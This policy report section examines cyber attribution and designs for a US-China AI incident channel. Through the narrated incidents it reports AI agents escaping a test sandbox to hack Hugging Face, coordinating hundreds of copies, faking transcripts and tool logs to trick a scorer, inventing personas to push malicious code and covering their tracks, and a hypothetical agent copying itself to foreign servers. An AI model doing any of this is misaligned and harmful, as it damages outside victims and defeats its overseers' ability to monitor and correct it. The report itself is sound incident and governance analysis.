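The Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* points out that governments often base their claims on intelligence they will not share, which leaves outsiders unsure how they reached their findings. If American officials accused a Chinese security service because of an intercepted call, they could not play the recording to Beijing without exposing their source. Chinese diplomats who knew nothing of the operation would have little reason to believe them.

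American intelligence agencies attach a level of confidence to their judgements. High confidence means good evidence from several sources, moderate confidence means credible evidence with less corroboration, and low confidence means fragmentary or doubtful evidence. Even agencies within one government can disagree. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia's leadership wanted to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. Two governments could require high confidence before removing a case from their incident channel, but they would have to agree whose confidence counts.

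### How long attribution takes

EuRepoC measures the time from the start of an incident to its public attribution. Most attributions come within four months, but some take 50 months or longer. These figures combine attackers' own claims of responsibility with official accusations and indictments, which tend to come later. A ransomware gang, for example, may name itself quickly to press its victim to pay. EuRepoC also finds that attribution is getting faster, but this may be partly an illusion, because recent attacks that will take years to attribute are not yet in the figures.

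Three well-known cases show how slow governments can be to establish who was behind an incident. WannaCry was a ransomware worm that disrupted British hospitals, and NotPetya was a destructive worm that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. In the SolarWinds case, spies hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. The table compares them with the Binance theft and with an intrusion at Germany's air traffic control agency described in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026).

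| Incident | Start | Formal government accusation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | May 2017 | December 2017, by the United States against North Korea | 7 months |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | February 2018, by Britain and the United States against Russia | Almost 8 months |
| SolarWinds | Malicious updates from March 2020, discovered in December | April 2021, by the United States against Russia | 13 months from the first updates, 4 from discovery |
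| German air traffic control | August 2024 | 2025, by Germany against a Russian state group | At least 4 months |
| Binance | October 2026 | October 2026, by the FBI against North Korea | About 2 days |

Uncertainty explains only part of these delays. In January 2021, about three weeks after the SolarWinds intrusion was discovered, American agencies said that it was probably Russian. German media reports suggested that Russia was responsible soon after the air traffic control breach. Governments also spend time preparing sanctions, consulting allies and deciding whether an accusation is worth the trouble. Officials on one side of an incident channel might therefore privately suspect the other side for months while treating the incident as a shared risk.

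Even a successful attribution may not name a country. Bendiek and colleagues report that 23 of the 41 ransomware attacks EuRepoC recorded in EU countries had been publicly linked to criminal groups, but most of these attributions gave no country of origin. Joint attributions by several states are exceptionally rare in EuRepoC's data. The United States and China are therefore unlikely to agree on a culprit while an incident is under way.

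### Planted evidence and other errors

Nobody knows how often attributions are wrong, because investigators seldom learn the truth independently. EuRepoC records who accused whom, not whether they were right. However, known mistakes show what can go wrong. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, distinguish three errors:

- **Detection failure:** The victim does not notice an attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage.
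- **Misidentification:** The victim blames the wrong attacker. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action in Iraq, the Defense Department traced intrusions into its networks to Abu Dhabi and at first blamed Iraq. It even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.
- **False alarm:** The victim perceives an attack that did not happen. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack.

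Attackers can also deliberately lead investigators to blame the wrong party. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disrupted the Wi-Fi and took down the Games' website, so some spectators could not print their tickets. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer. Parts of it resembled the tools of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, and the attackers had used North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was also easy to suspect because it had already hacked Sony Pictures.

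Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then checked a hidden record that shows which software tools built a program. The record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from a Lazarus program, but it did not fit the code around it. They concluded that someone had copied it there to frame Lazarus. Without that mistake, the forgery might have gone undetected for longer. American officials speaking anonymously to the press blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, within weeks of the attack. US prosecutors charged six GRU officers in October 2020, 32 months after the attack.

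### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 investigators faced an attack that no person had ordered. The victim was Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend, taken credentials and reached some internal datasets. The company had contained the intrusion, hired forensic specialists and told the police. It did not know which model had powered the agents, or whether that model ran on a developer's servers or was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run it.

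The company did know a great deal about what the agents had done. Its AI tools had flagged the intrusion, and it used other AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of this defence.

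OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, did not yet know that it was responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later one of its security tools flagged unusual activity connected with a test of its models, but staff saw no link to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they found the link on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the breach. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

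These matches connected the two investigations. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI, but the name alone could have been a planted clue. The stolen credentials were stronger evidence because both companies had found them independently. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal evaluation.

The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures how well models can find and exploit security flaws. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do and had tried to isolate them from the internet. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software that supplied their program packages. They could reach the internet from 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts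 of Hugging Face, running code on 41 of its servers and downloading four private code repositories.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes an attack by AI agents that would have looked highly organised to an outsider. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. One lead agent often assigned work to others. An investigator could reasonably have attributed the attack to a large hacking group or an intelligence service.

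OpenAI had much of the evidence it needed before the attack began, but nobody had connected it. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in May, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a security tool detected agents probing the network, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue.

Finding the culprit left questions about other parties' roles and the agents' motive. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that Hugging Face had to correct its account of those roles on 30 July. ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test, and an unknown third party had set up an outside application that the agents used. Investigators also disagreed about the motive, even though they had the agents' written reasoning, which they almost never have for human hackers. OpenAI said on 21 July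 that the agents had broken in to steal the test's answers. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood concluded in August that the agents could already produce the answers, and had mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate.

### What changes when an AI agent does the work

When an AI agent runs on a developer's servers, the developer's logs and account records may be the best evidence of who launched it. They can show the instructions, the account they came from, how the user paid and each step the agent took. Such records helped Anthropic uncover the espionage campaign it disclosed in 2025.

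They can even reveal attacks that the victims missed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases after OpenAI's announcement. Within about a day, it found that its models had broken into three organisations, beginning in April. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. In one case, a model had uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and a security company's scanner had run it. The model did not know the company existed, so an investigator looking for a motive among the company's rivals or enemies would have found nothing.

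These records are useful only if the developer looks at them and tells someone. In the Hugging Face case, there were few of the usual clues to an attacker's identity. Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* notes that the agents had no public persona, no team reusing familiar methods and no fixed control servers, and concludes that the case closed only because OpenAI came forward. Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) points out that OpenAI was arguably not legally required to do so.

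An agent may also falsify the records. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports METR's findings that at least a fifth of the agents involved were interested in altering their transcripts and that a few found a way to fake records of their tool use. They wanted to fool the test's scorer, but investigators would rely on the same transcripts, so separate network logs that the agents cannot change would be valuable. Agents can also mislead investigators unintentionally. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, warns that Hugging Face's evidence was full of agents' monologues and test code that looked like malicious software.

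Open-weight models leave no such records with their developers. Someone who downloads one and runs it on rented servers may keep logs, but investigators first have to find the servers. They must therefore rely on the older methods of tracing payments and internet addresses and looking for mistakes. Matching an agent's behaviour to a particular model would not help much, because criminals, students and intelligence services can all download the same model.

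Behaviour is an equally poor guide to whether anyone ordered an attack. In July 2026, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent used the anonymity network Tor and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A criminal or a spy might do the same, but nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Because AISI is part of the British government, a foreign investigator who traced the attack to its source could have correctly identified a state body and wrongly inferred that Britain had attacked.

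More than one developer has now had such an incident. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). An investigator who finds an autonomous intruder now has to consider whether it escaped from a test, as well as whether criminals or a foreign government deployed it.

### If the model had been Chinese

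The Hugging Face case was relatively easy to defuse because both companies were American and OpenAI admitted responsibility. Stella Biderman, who heads the non-profit EleutherAI, told The Washington Post that if the model had been Chinese, the incident "would be considered an act of cyberwarfare." She was predicting how people would react. Legally, a private laboratory's accident would not become a state attack just because the laboratory was in China.

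NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* builds on her remark with a scenario in which a non-state group uses an AI agent to shut down part of the American power grid. Influential commentators blame China on circumstantial evidence, the president retaliates against Chinese power grids, China responds, and the conflict escalates to missiles. NonZero considers this unlikely within a year or two but dangerous enough to justify serious efforts to prevent it.

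The Economist's Washington bureau chief, Shashank Joshi, disagreed. He thought the United States was unlikely to blame China wrongly for such an attack, and that retaliation in cyberspace usually stays limited. NonZero replied that this assumes competent intelligence agencies and a president who listens to them.

The 1998 case partly supports both sides. American officials blamed the wrong country at a tense moment and sent a team abroad, but they discovered the error in time. The Hugging Face case is a weaker test because the damage was small. The company did not accuse any country in its 16 July announcement, and OpenAI said who was behind the incident five days later. After a blackout, a president would face far more pressure to act within those five days, and a developer in Beijing or San Francisco might be much more reluctant to admit what it had done.

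### What mistaken blame does to deterrence

Threats of punishment deter attacks only if the victim can punish the right party. Baliga and colleagues modeled this problem mathematically, with several possible attackers and one defender. Each attacker gains something from attacking but suffers if the defender retaliates. The defender sees imperfect evidence of whether an attack happened and who was responsible. It benefits from retaliating against the guilty party but suffers an extra loss if it hits an innocent one.

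A simplified version shows how the model works. Let *a* be the probability that a country attacks, and *e* the probability that its attack would leave the evidence the defender has found. Leaving false alarms aside, the defender's belief that country 1 is guilty is

*a*₁*e*₁ / (*a*₁*e*₁ + *a*₂*e*₂ + …).

If correct retaliation gains the defender *g* and mistaken retaliation loses it *w*, the defender gains on average by retaliating when it puts the probability that the suspect is responsible above *w* / (*g* + *w*). With *g* = 3 and *w* = 2, the threshold is 40%.

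Suppose two countries are suspects, each with a 10% chance of attacking, and the evidence fits both equally well. The defender gives each a 50% chance of being guilty, which is enough to retaliate against either. If country 1's chance of attacking rises to 30%, the defender's suspicion of it rises to 75%, while suspicion of country 2 falls to 25%. Country 2 can now attack with little fear of punishment. When it attacks more often, it draws suspicion away from country 1, which becomes bolder too.

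Countries can therefore hide behind one another even if they never cooperate, so deterrence cannot work purely between pairs of countries. If the United States concentrated on China and Russia, others would attack more, and their attacks would give China and Russia better cover. By the same logic, more attacks by criminals' AI agents would make it easier for states to hide their own. The model also predicts that attackers are more likely to imitate aggressive countries and those whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute, which fits Russia's imitation of North Korea in 2018.

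Mistaken blame also weakens deterrence because a government that expects to be punished for other people's attacks gains less by refraining from its own. In the model, deterrence therefore gets stronger when there are fewer false alarms, or when a victim fails to detect an attack instead of blaming the wrong country for it.

Better attribution can backfire. Suppose a defender suffers 100 attacks and is 80% sure each time that country 1 is responsible. It retaliates whenever it is at least 70% sure, so it punishes country 1 all 100 times, 20 of them wrongly. A new forensic tool then lets the defender prove country 1's guilt in 50 cases. In the other 50, it is only 60% sure, because country 1 was responsible for 30 of them. The defender now retaliates only in the 50 proven cases. It no longer punishes country 1 wrongly, but country 1 escapes punishment for 30 of its attacks, which may tempt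 it to attack more. Detecting more attacks can also weaken deterrence if the additional attacks are hard to attribute.

A defender that can commit to a policy in advance may therefore do better to retaliate more strongly when it can identify the attacker and less strongly when the evidence is especially ambiguous. It should not just threaten harsher retaliation for every attack. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article for a general audience, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn that hitting back hard every time risks punishing the wrong party and starting a much larger conflict.

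These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of how governments behave. The model assumes that attackers choose whether to attack, which fits AI incidents poorly. Nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, so threatening to retaliate against a government could not have deterred the agents, although the threat of penalties might have made the company contain them better.

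## How a report travels from a company to a foreign government

A warning to Beijing about the runaway test agent starts with the American company that lost control of it. Engineers must notice the escape, managers and lawyers must decide to report it, and a public office must pass the report on. Someone in Washington must then decide to tell Beijing, and a Chinese office must read the message and act on it. Any of these people can delay the warning, and most can stop it.

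### Inside the company

The engineer on duty is the first person who can stop a report from going further. Monitoring tools raise many alarms, most of them harmless. OpenAI missed early warning signs before it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A reporting deadline could not have helped during that time, because nobody knew there was an incident to report.

Once the engineer raises the alarm, lawyers ask whether the law requires a report and by when. In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. In Illinois, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A cautious lawyer could therefore argue for finishing the investigation before reporting in California, but would find that harder to argue in Illinois.

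Deadlines can also be too short. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), warned against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The forum represents the leading developers, who have an interest in longer deadlines, but early accounts of incidents are often wrong. Arnold and Llerena suggest that if rapid reporting would interfere with containment, the company should send a bare notice at once and a full report after it has dealt with the emergency.

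Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model can't help a programmer without security training to find and exploit flaws in realistic conditions. Any later event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, even if nobody was harmed, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. Engineers could then check an alarm against a list of claims instead of debating what "serious" means. However, Ortega designed the scheme for models already released to the public, so it would have to cover internal testing too before it could apply to the runaway agent.

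### What domestic law makes visible

Of the three American state laws on incidents involving advanced models, only California's SB 53 is in force in December 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, although Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of its duties begin only in 2028. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, lists the duties on safety frameworks and audits among those that begin in 2028, which suggests that incident reporting starts in 2027.

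| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same definition | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
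| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Same definition | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Damage to networks, data or services above a set level, whether or not AI is involved | 1 to 4 hours, depending on the operator | Sector regulators, police or cyberspace offices |

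The three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The third kind is a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. If a criminal gang stole a company's best model, the company would not have to tell California until somebody got hurt. By then, a warning to other governments would be much less useful.

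The fourth branch applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no injury results. The deception must take place outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena checked the Hugging Face incident against each condition. OpenAI's agents had bypassed their restrictions, but public accounts at the time did not show that the agents had tried to hide it. The second condition was arguably met, since the test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The third was the hardest to satisfy because the damage was small and nobody was injured. All the conditions must hold, so Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

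METR's later finding that some agents had faked records of their tool use strengthens the case on the first condition but adds little on the third. Arnold and Llerena also object more generally that a company often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or what this implies about catastrophic risk, until someone investigates. The law therefore makes a report depend on the results of an investigation that the report itself should start. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, including in models the public can't use.

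The EU rules cover more. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Under the Code, cybersecurity breaches include the theft of model weights and a model copying its own weights to an outside server.

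If the runaway agent ran on a model that its developer sells in Europe, EU authorities should therefore receive a report within five days, while California might never receive one. The reporting rules are less clear for a research model that the developer never intends to release.

China's rules have the shortest deadlines, but they are not specific to AI. Under national measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a significant cybersecurity incident within one hour, central government bodies within two hours and most other operators within four. One threshold for significance is a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Software faults count as well as attacks, so an operator does not need to know the cause before reporting. But the incident must have harmed a network, its data or the services that run on it, so the measures probably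 would not require a Chinese laboratory to report a model that had begun deceiving its testers without damaging anything.

The National Emergency Response Plan of 2025, which covers AI security incidents, does not clearly fill this gap. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) surveys reporting mandates as of November 2025 and, for China, cites the 2023 rules on generative AI instead. Those rules require companies to report illegal content, which is a poor substitute for reporting runaway models.

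### From the first office to the national government

If the company does report to California, the Office of Emergency Services must review the report, according to the text of SB 53 on CounselStack. That office or the attorney general may then send it to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. They must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law doesn't require either of them to send the report, sets no deadline for doing so, and doesn't mention foreign governments.

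The US federal government had no central database for such reports either, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). A developer that wanted to reach it quickly would probably call the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. CAISI has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The fastest American route therefore depends on the company's willingness to report and on staff being available to take the call.

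A report could also reach the US government through the EU. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the European Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements, and the other country must have signed a confidentiality arrangement that adequately protects the information. Arnold and Llerena see this as a low-effort way for American officials to learn about incidents that aren't reported under US state laws, and urge the United States to prepare for it.

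Article 78(5) permits sharing but does not require it, and the two sides would have to negotiate the confidentiality arrangement before an incident. It also refers to regulatory authorities, and CAISI is not one. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), fits that description better, but the EU seems unlikely to trust it with an American company's secrets. A warning that contained nothing confidential would probably not need Article 78(5).

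### The decision to notify abroad

No American agency is clearly responsible for this decision. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which the officials who understand advanced models have little power and those with power can't evaluate them. CAISI's staff could judge how dangerous the runaway agent is, but they have little political protection. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head four days after he started, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations.

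The agencies with more power have other reasons to hesitate. The National Security Agency (NSA) both defends networks and breaks into them, so it might object to a message revealing a software flaw that the agent had exploited. Prosecutors might want to protect a criminal case, and the company might fear for its trade secrets. Officials close to the president might not want to tell a rival that an American laboratory had lost control of its model. A request from any of them for another day of analysis could have the same effect as an outright refusal.

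A threshold agreed in advance would make such delays harder to defend. An undated proposal, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, would cover incidents in which an AI system causes any of the following:

- death or serious harm to more than one person;
- economic losses of more than $200,000;
- a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure lasting more than an hour.

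The governments would report within 48 hours of the incident. These triggers are easy to apply, but the financial one is far too low. Wei and Heim mention a single AI-assisted scam that cost $25.6 million, or 128 times the threshold, and reports of such frauds would soon crowd out urgent messages. The runaway agent would not qualify, because it has not yet hurt anyone or cost much. Gomez and colleagues' rule suits this case better, because a developer's being unable to shut a system down is enough for escalation.

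The 48-hour limit also conflicts with domestic law. An American government that waited for a California report could miss the limit by almost two weeks. Even if the company followed every rule, the government could miss the limit if the company took several days to notice the incident, as OpenAI did. A workable deadline would have to start when the government learns of the incident, and it would achieve little unless companies had a similar deadline.

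### The message

A message about the runaway agent could fit on one page. The details below are invented.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | The developer detected the event at 02:10 UTC on 3 March. The first copy probably dates from about 21:40 UTC on 2 March. |
| System | A test version of a coding agent, not on public sale. It can run without its developer. |
| Observed behaviour | It copied itself to at least 14 rented servers in four countries outside the United States, including five in China. It is renting more server time. |
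| Containment status | The developer has stopped six copies, none of them in China. It cannot stop the other eight. |
| Systems at risk | The hosting companies on the attached list. There is no sign so far of attempts to enter power, water or hospital networks. |
| Help wanted | Disconnect the five listed servers, preserve their disks and logs, and confirm the time at which each one stopped. |
| What is unknown | Whether more copies exist, why the agent left its test environment, and whether anyone outside the company helped it. |
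| Next update | Within six hours, or sooner if the agent damages anything. |

Existing forms cover parts of this. The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework has 29 criteria, including the type and severity of the harm, the economic sector and details of the model. Only seven are mandatory. Both governments could translate the framework's terms once and reuse them, but it is designed to make incidents comparable across countries, so many of its fields can wait until the emergency is over. The terms also need work, because laws and databases differ on whether near misses count as incidents and whether actual harm is necessary, according to an OECD finding cited by Gomez and colleagues.

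The bilateral proposal is closer to what an emergency requires. Its summary would contain a model card (a document describing a model's abilities and limits), the nature of the failure, the containment status, the impact and follow-up measures. It leaves out requests for help and what the sender does not know. Including a model card is also a problem, because an unreleased model may not have one, and an existing card could reveal how far ahead the developer is.

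California's form would be of little use to a foreign government. The company gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. IRMI says New York's form closely follows California's, and Morrison Foerster says the same of Illinois's. A company could fill in all four fields without mentioning whether it had stopped the agent or which countries the agent had reached, so American officials would have to call the company before they could write the message. A Chinese operator must give its authorities much more, including the measures it has taken, the likely course of events and the help it needs. It must also provide clues about possible attackers, which officials would need to remove before sending the report abroad.

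Elmgren and Koh recommend keeping attribution out of the message, but this is hard because the recipient will wonder about it anyway. The example addresses this by listing outside involvement among the unknowns, which is honest and accuses nobody. That line would be misleading if American officials already had evidence of a Chinese operation. In that case, they should leave it out, but they could still report that the agent was loose.

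Several other things should stay out:

- **Model weights, prompts that defeat safeguards, and working attack code:** They would help the recipient, or anyone who intercepted the message, to repeat the incident.
- **Intelligence sources:** An address that came from an intercepted call should appear only if the sender can also obtain it from the company's logs.
- **Detailed capability scores:** American officials are keeping the thresholds in their new cyber tests classified because these could reveal what the government can do in cyberspace.
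- **Personal data and admissions of legal fault:** Neither helps anyone stop the agent, and an admission would bring lawyers into every draft.

The hardest choice concerns software flaws. If the agent spreads through a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed, Chinese engineers may need to know about it to protect their servers, but Chinese hackers could use it against American ones. Wei and Heim make the general point that information about safety hazards is vital for learning, while information about security weaknesses carries its own risks. A sensible message would describe the protective step, such as blocking a certain kind of connection, and leave out the technical details until a fix existed, although skilled engineers might still work out the flaw from the advice. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, similarly thought that cooperation could begin with limited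 technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

### Receipt, acknowledgement and follow-up

If the message arrives in Beijing at night, a duty officer has to recognise it as genuine, translate it and find a technical expert. The expert has to identify the hosting companies and reach someone with the power to disconnect their servers. If the duty officer needs a minister's approval before calling the expert, the agent has hours more to operate.

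An acknowledgement should therefore be automatic and give only the time of receipt, a reference number and the name of a technical contact. Both sides would agree beforehand that acknowledging a report does not mean accepting its account or any responsibility, so a nervous official could send the acknowledgement without asking anyone. The substantive reply, such as "three servers disconnected, two not found", could come later.

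The sender's first message will contain mistakes, and a correction needs the same reference number so that the recipient does not take it for a second incident. California already lets developers amend their reports when they learn more. A closing message should state when the last known copy stopped running and what remains uncertain. Participants in the review meetings that Godek and Elmgren propose could then examine that message.

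The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting, which sends information in one direction to an authority, from incident response, in which several parties work together to contain the damage. It warns governments not to assume that a reporting mandate gives them the capacity to respond. The same applies between countries, because even a perfect warning accomplishes little if the recipient has no one who can find the servers. Regular test messages, each with a harmless practice request for the recipient to answer, would show both sides how long the whole chain takes.

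### Which offices should host the channel

Elmgren and Koh propose that the State Department lead on the American side, with support from CAISI. The department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notifications with Moscow. The center's director comes from the State Department, and the deputy is a senior military officer. An AI version could have a diplomat as director and a deputy from CAISI. In China, the foreign ministry would work with the CAC, which reviews AI models before release and has close ties to the political leadership. Elmgren and Koh also consider letting the CAC lead, so that messages reach engineers sooner.

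This arrangement pairs similar offices, which the two governments have struggled to do before. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the 2024 Geneva talks a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society instead describes generalists on both sides, and partly blames that for the dialogue's collapse after the change of administration in Washington. The accounts differ about the Americans, but both suggest that each government should have a diplomat and an engineer available.

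The technical partners still differ in that the CAC regulates companies and can punish them, while CAISI can do neither. Wei and Heim found in a review of nine industries that bodies without regulatory powers tend to earn more trust from the people who report to them. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, has NASA run its voluntary reporting system because NASA does not regulate airlines. CAISI may therefore hear about problems early, but it can't force companies to report them. The CAC can probably force companies to report but is likely to hear about problems later.

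Other hosts have advantages too:

- **Military commands** have staff on duty at all hours. But apart from the risk of political disruption, a call from a general about a runaway civilian agent could look like the start of a confrontation.
- **The US Treasury** has the president's confidence and an established Chinese counterpart. American and Chinese economic officials had already discussed early warnings in New York, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. But Asia Society notes that Treasury has a small staff for this work and little history in AI. A Treasury channel would also be close to the trade dispute. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the September summit extended the trade truce by only two months.
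- **Computer emergency teams**, the national offices that help organisations deal with cyberattacks, know how to trace servers and get them disconnected. They are the best host for the runaway agent. They are less suited to a model that has helped someone design a pathogen, and they can't make political decisions.

The IAPS pairing seems the best default because its diplomats can handle any kind of incident and its technical staff understand models. It would work better with a direct link between the two emergency teams, so that engineers could start on the list of servers while the diplomats checked the translation. Treasury could help create the channel without running it. Bessent's influence may be necessary to make other agencies cooperate, but a named duty desk could continue after he leaves office.

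### Designs with more than two countries

In the example, the agent has reached three countries besides the United States and China. Elmgren and Koh wanted a bilateral channel for its speed and simplicity, but a report can't reach the other three countries through it.

The Future Society, a non-profit, argues that existing mechanisms for sharing and responding to cross-border AI risks are inadequate. Its August 2026 report on cross-border incident infrastructure proposes six pillars, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*. Caio Machado, one of its authors, also worked with Gomez on the escalation criteria. Gomez and Machado argue that, in any such design, thresholds work only if it is clear who holds which data at each stage of an incident. An international body with excellent criteria could still miss the runaway agent if the only person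 with the relevant logs worked for the developer.

According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, speakers at a session of a 2026 summit called for a new international incident-response centre, transparent reporting and open-source safety tools. They also wanted middle powers and developing countries to have a larger part. The centre would help countries that host servers and suffer harm but have no advanced developers of their own. However, it would take years to build, and neither the United States nor China is likely to send it sensitive details early on.

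*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Chatham House, 2026) concludes from case studies of past crises that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. For example, it suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and that the UN's digital technology office could write protocols for cross-border incidents. Such bodies can act within their mandates without waiting for a new treaty. But the Financial Stability Board would be useful only if the agent threatened markets, and a UN protocol would still need national offices to send and answer the messages.

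A bilateral channel and a wider network could use the same form. American officials could send the one-page message to Beijing and, with a different list of servers, to the other three governments. Sending it to more governments would increase the risk of a leak, but Chinese officials could ask another recipient whether its account matched theirs, and might then find it easier to believe that the Americans were describing an accident.

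## Malfunctions and loss of control

Malfunctions and losses of control are the clearest shared risks because nobody meant them to happen. American officials who warn Beijing about a runaway American AI agent are admitting a failure, not accusing anyone, and they want Chinese engineers to stop it. Both governments can start work without agreeing on who is to blame, whereas after a theft or a criminal attack, the police have to catch someone whom the notified government may be protecting.

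The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report published before the September talks, bases the case for cooperation on self-interest instead of trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The party probably believes that its own laboratories are under control, and worries more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If so, Beijing has a strong reason to want American warnings. But this is a guess about what party leaders think, and if it is right, Beijing will also see less need to prepare warnings of its own.

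### What a foreign government can do with a warning

A notified government's role depends on whether the operator can still stop the AI system. After a malfunction, the operator can still stop it, so the notified government mainly has to protect its own people. For example, if an AI system that balances a power grid misreads its sensors, the grid operator in the neighbouring country can cut the shared line, switch its own plants to manual control and check whether it runs the same software.

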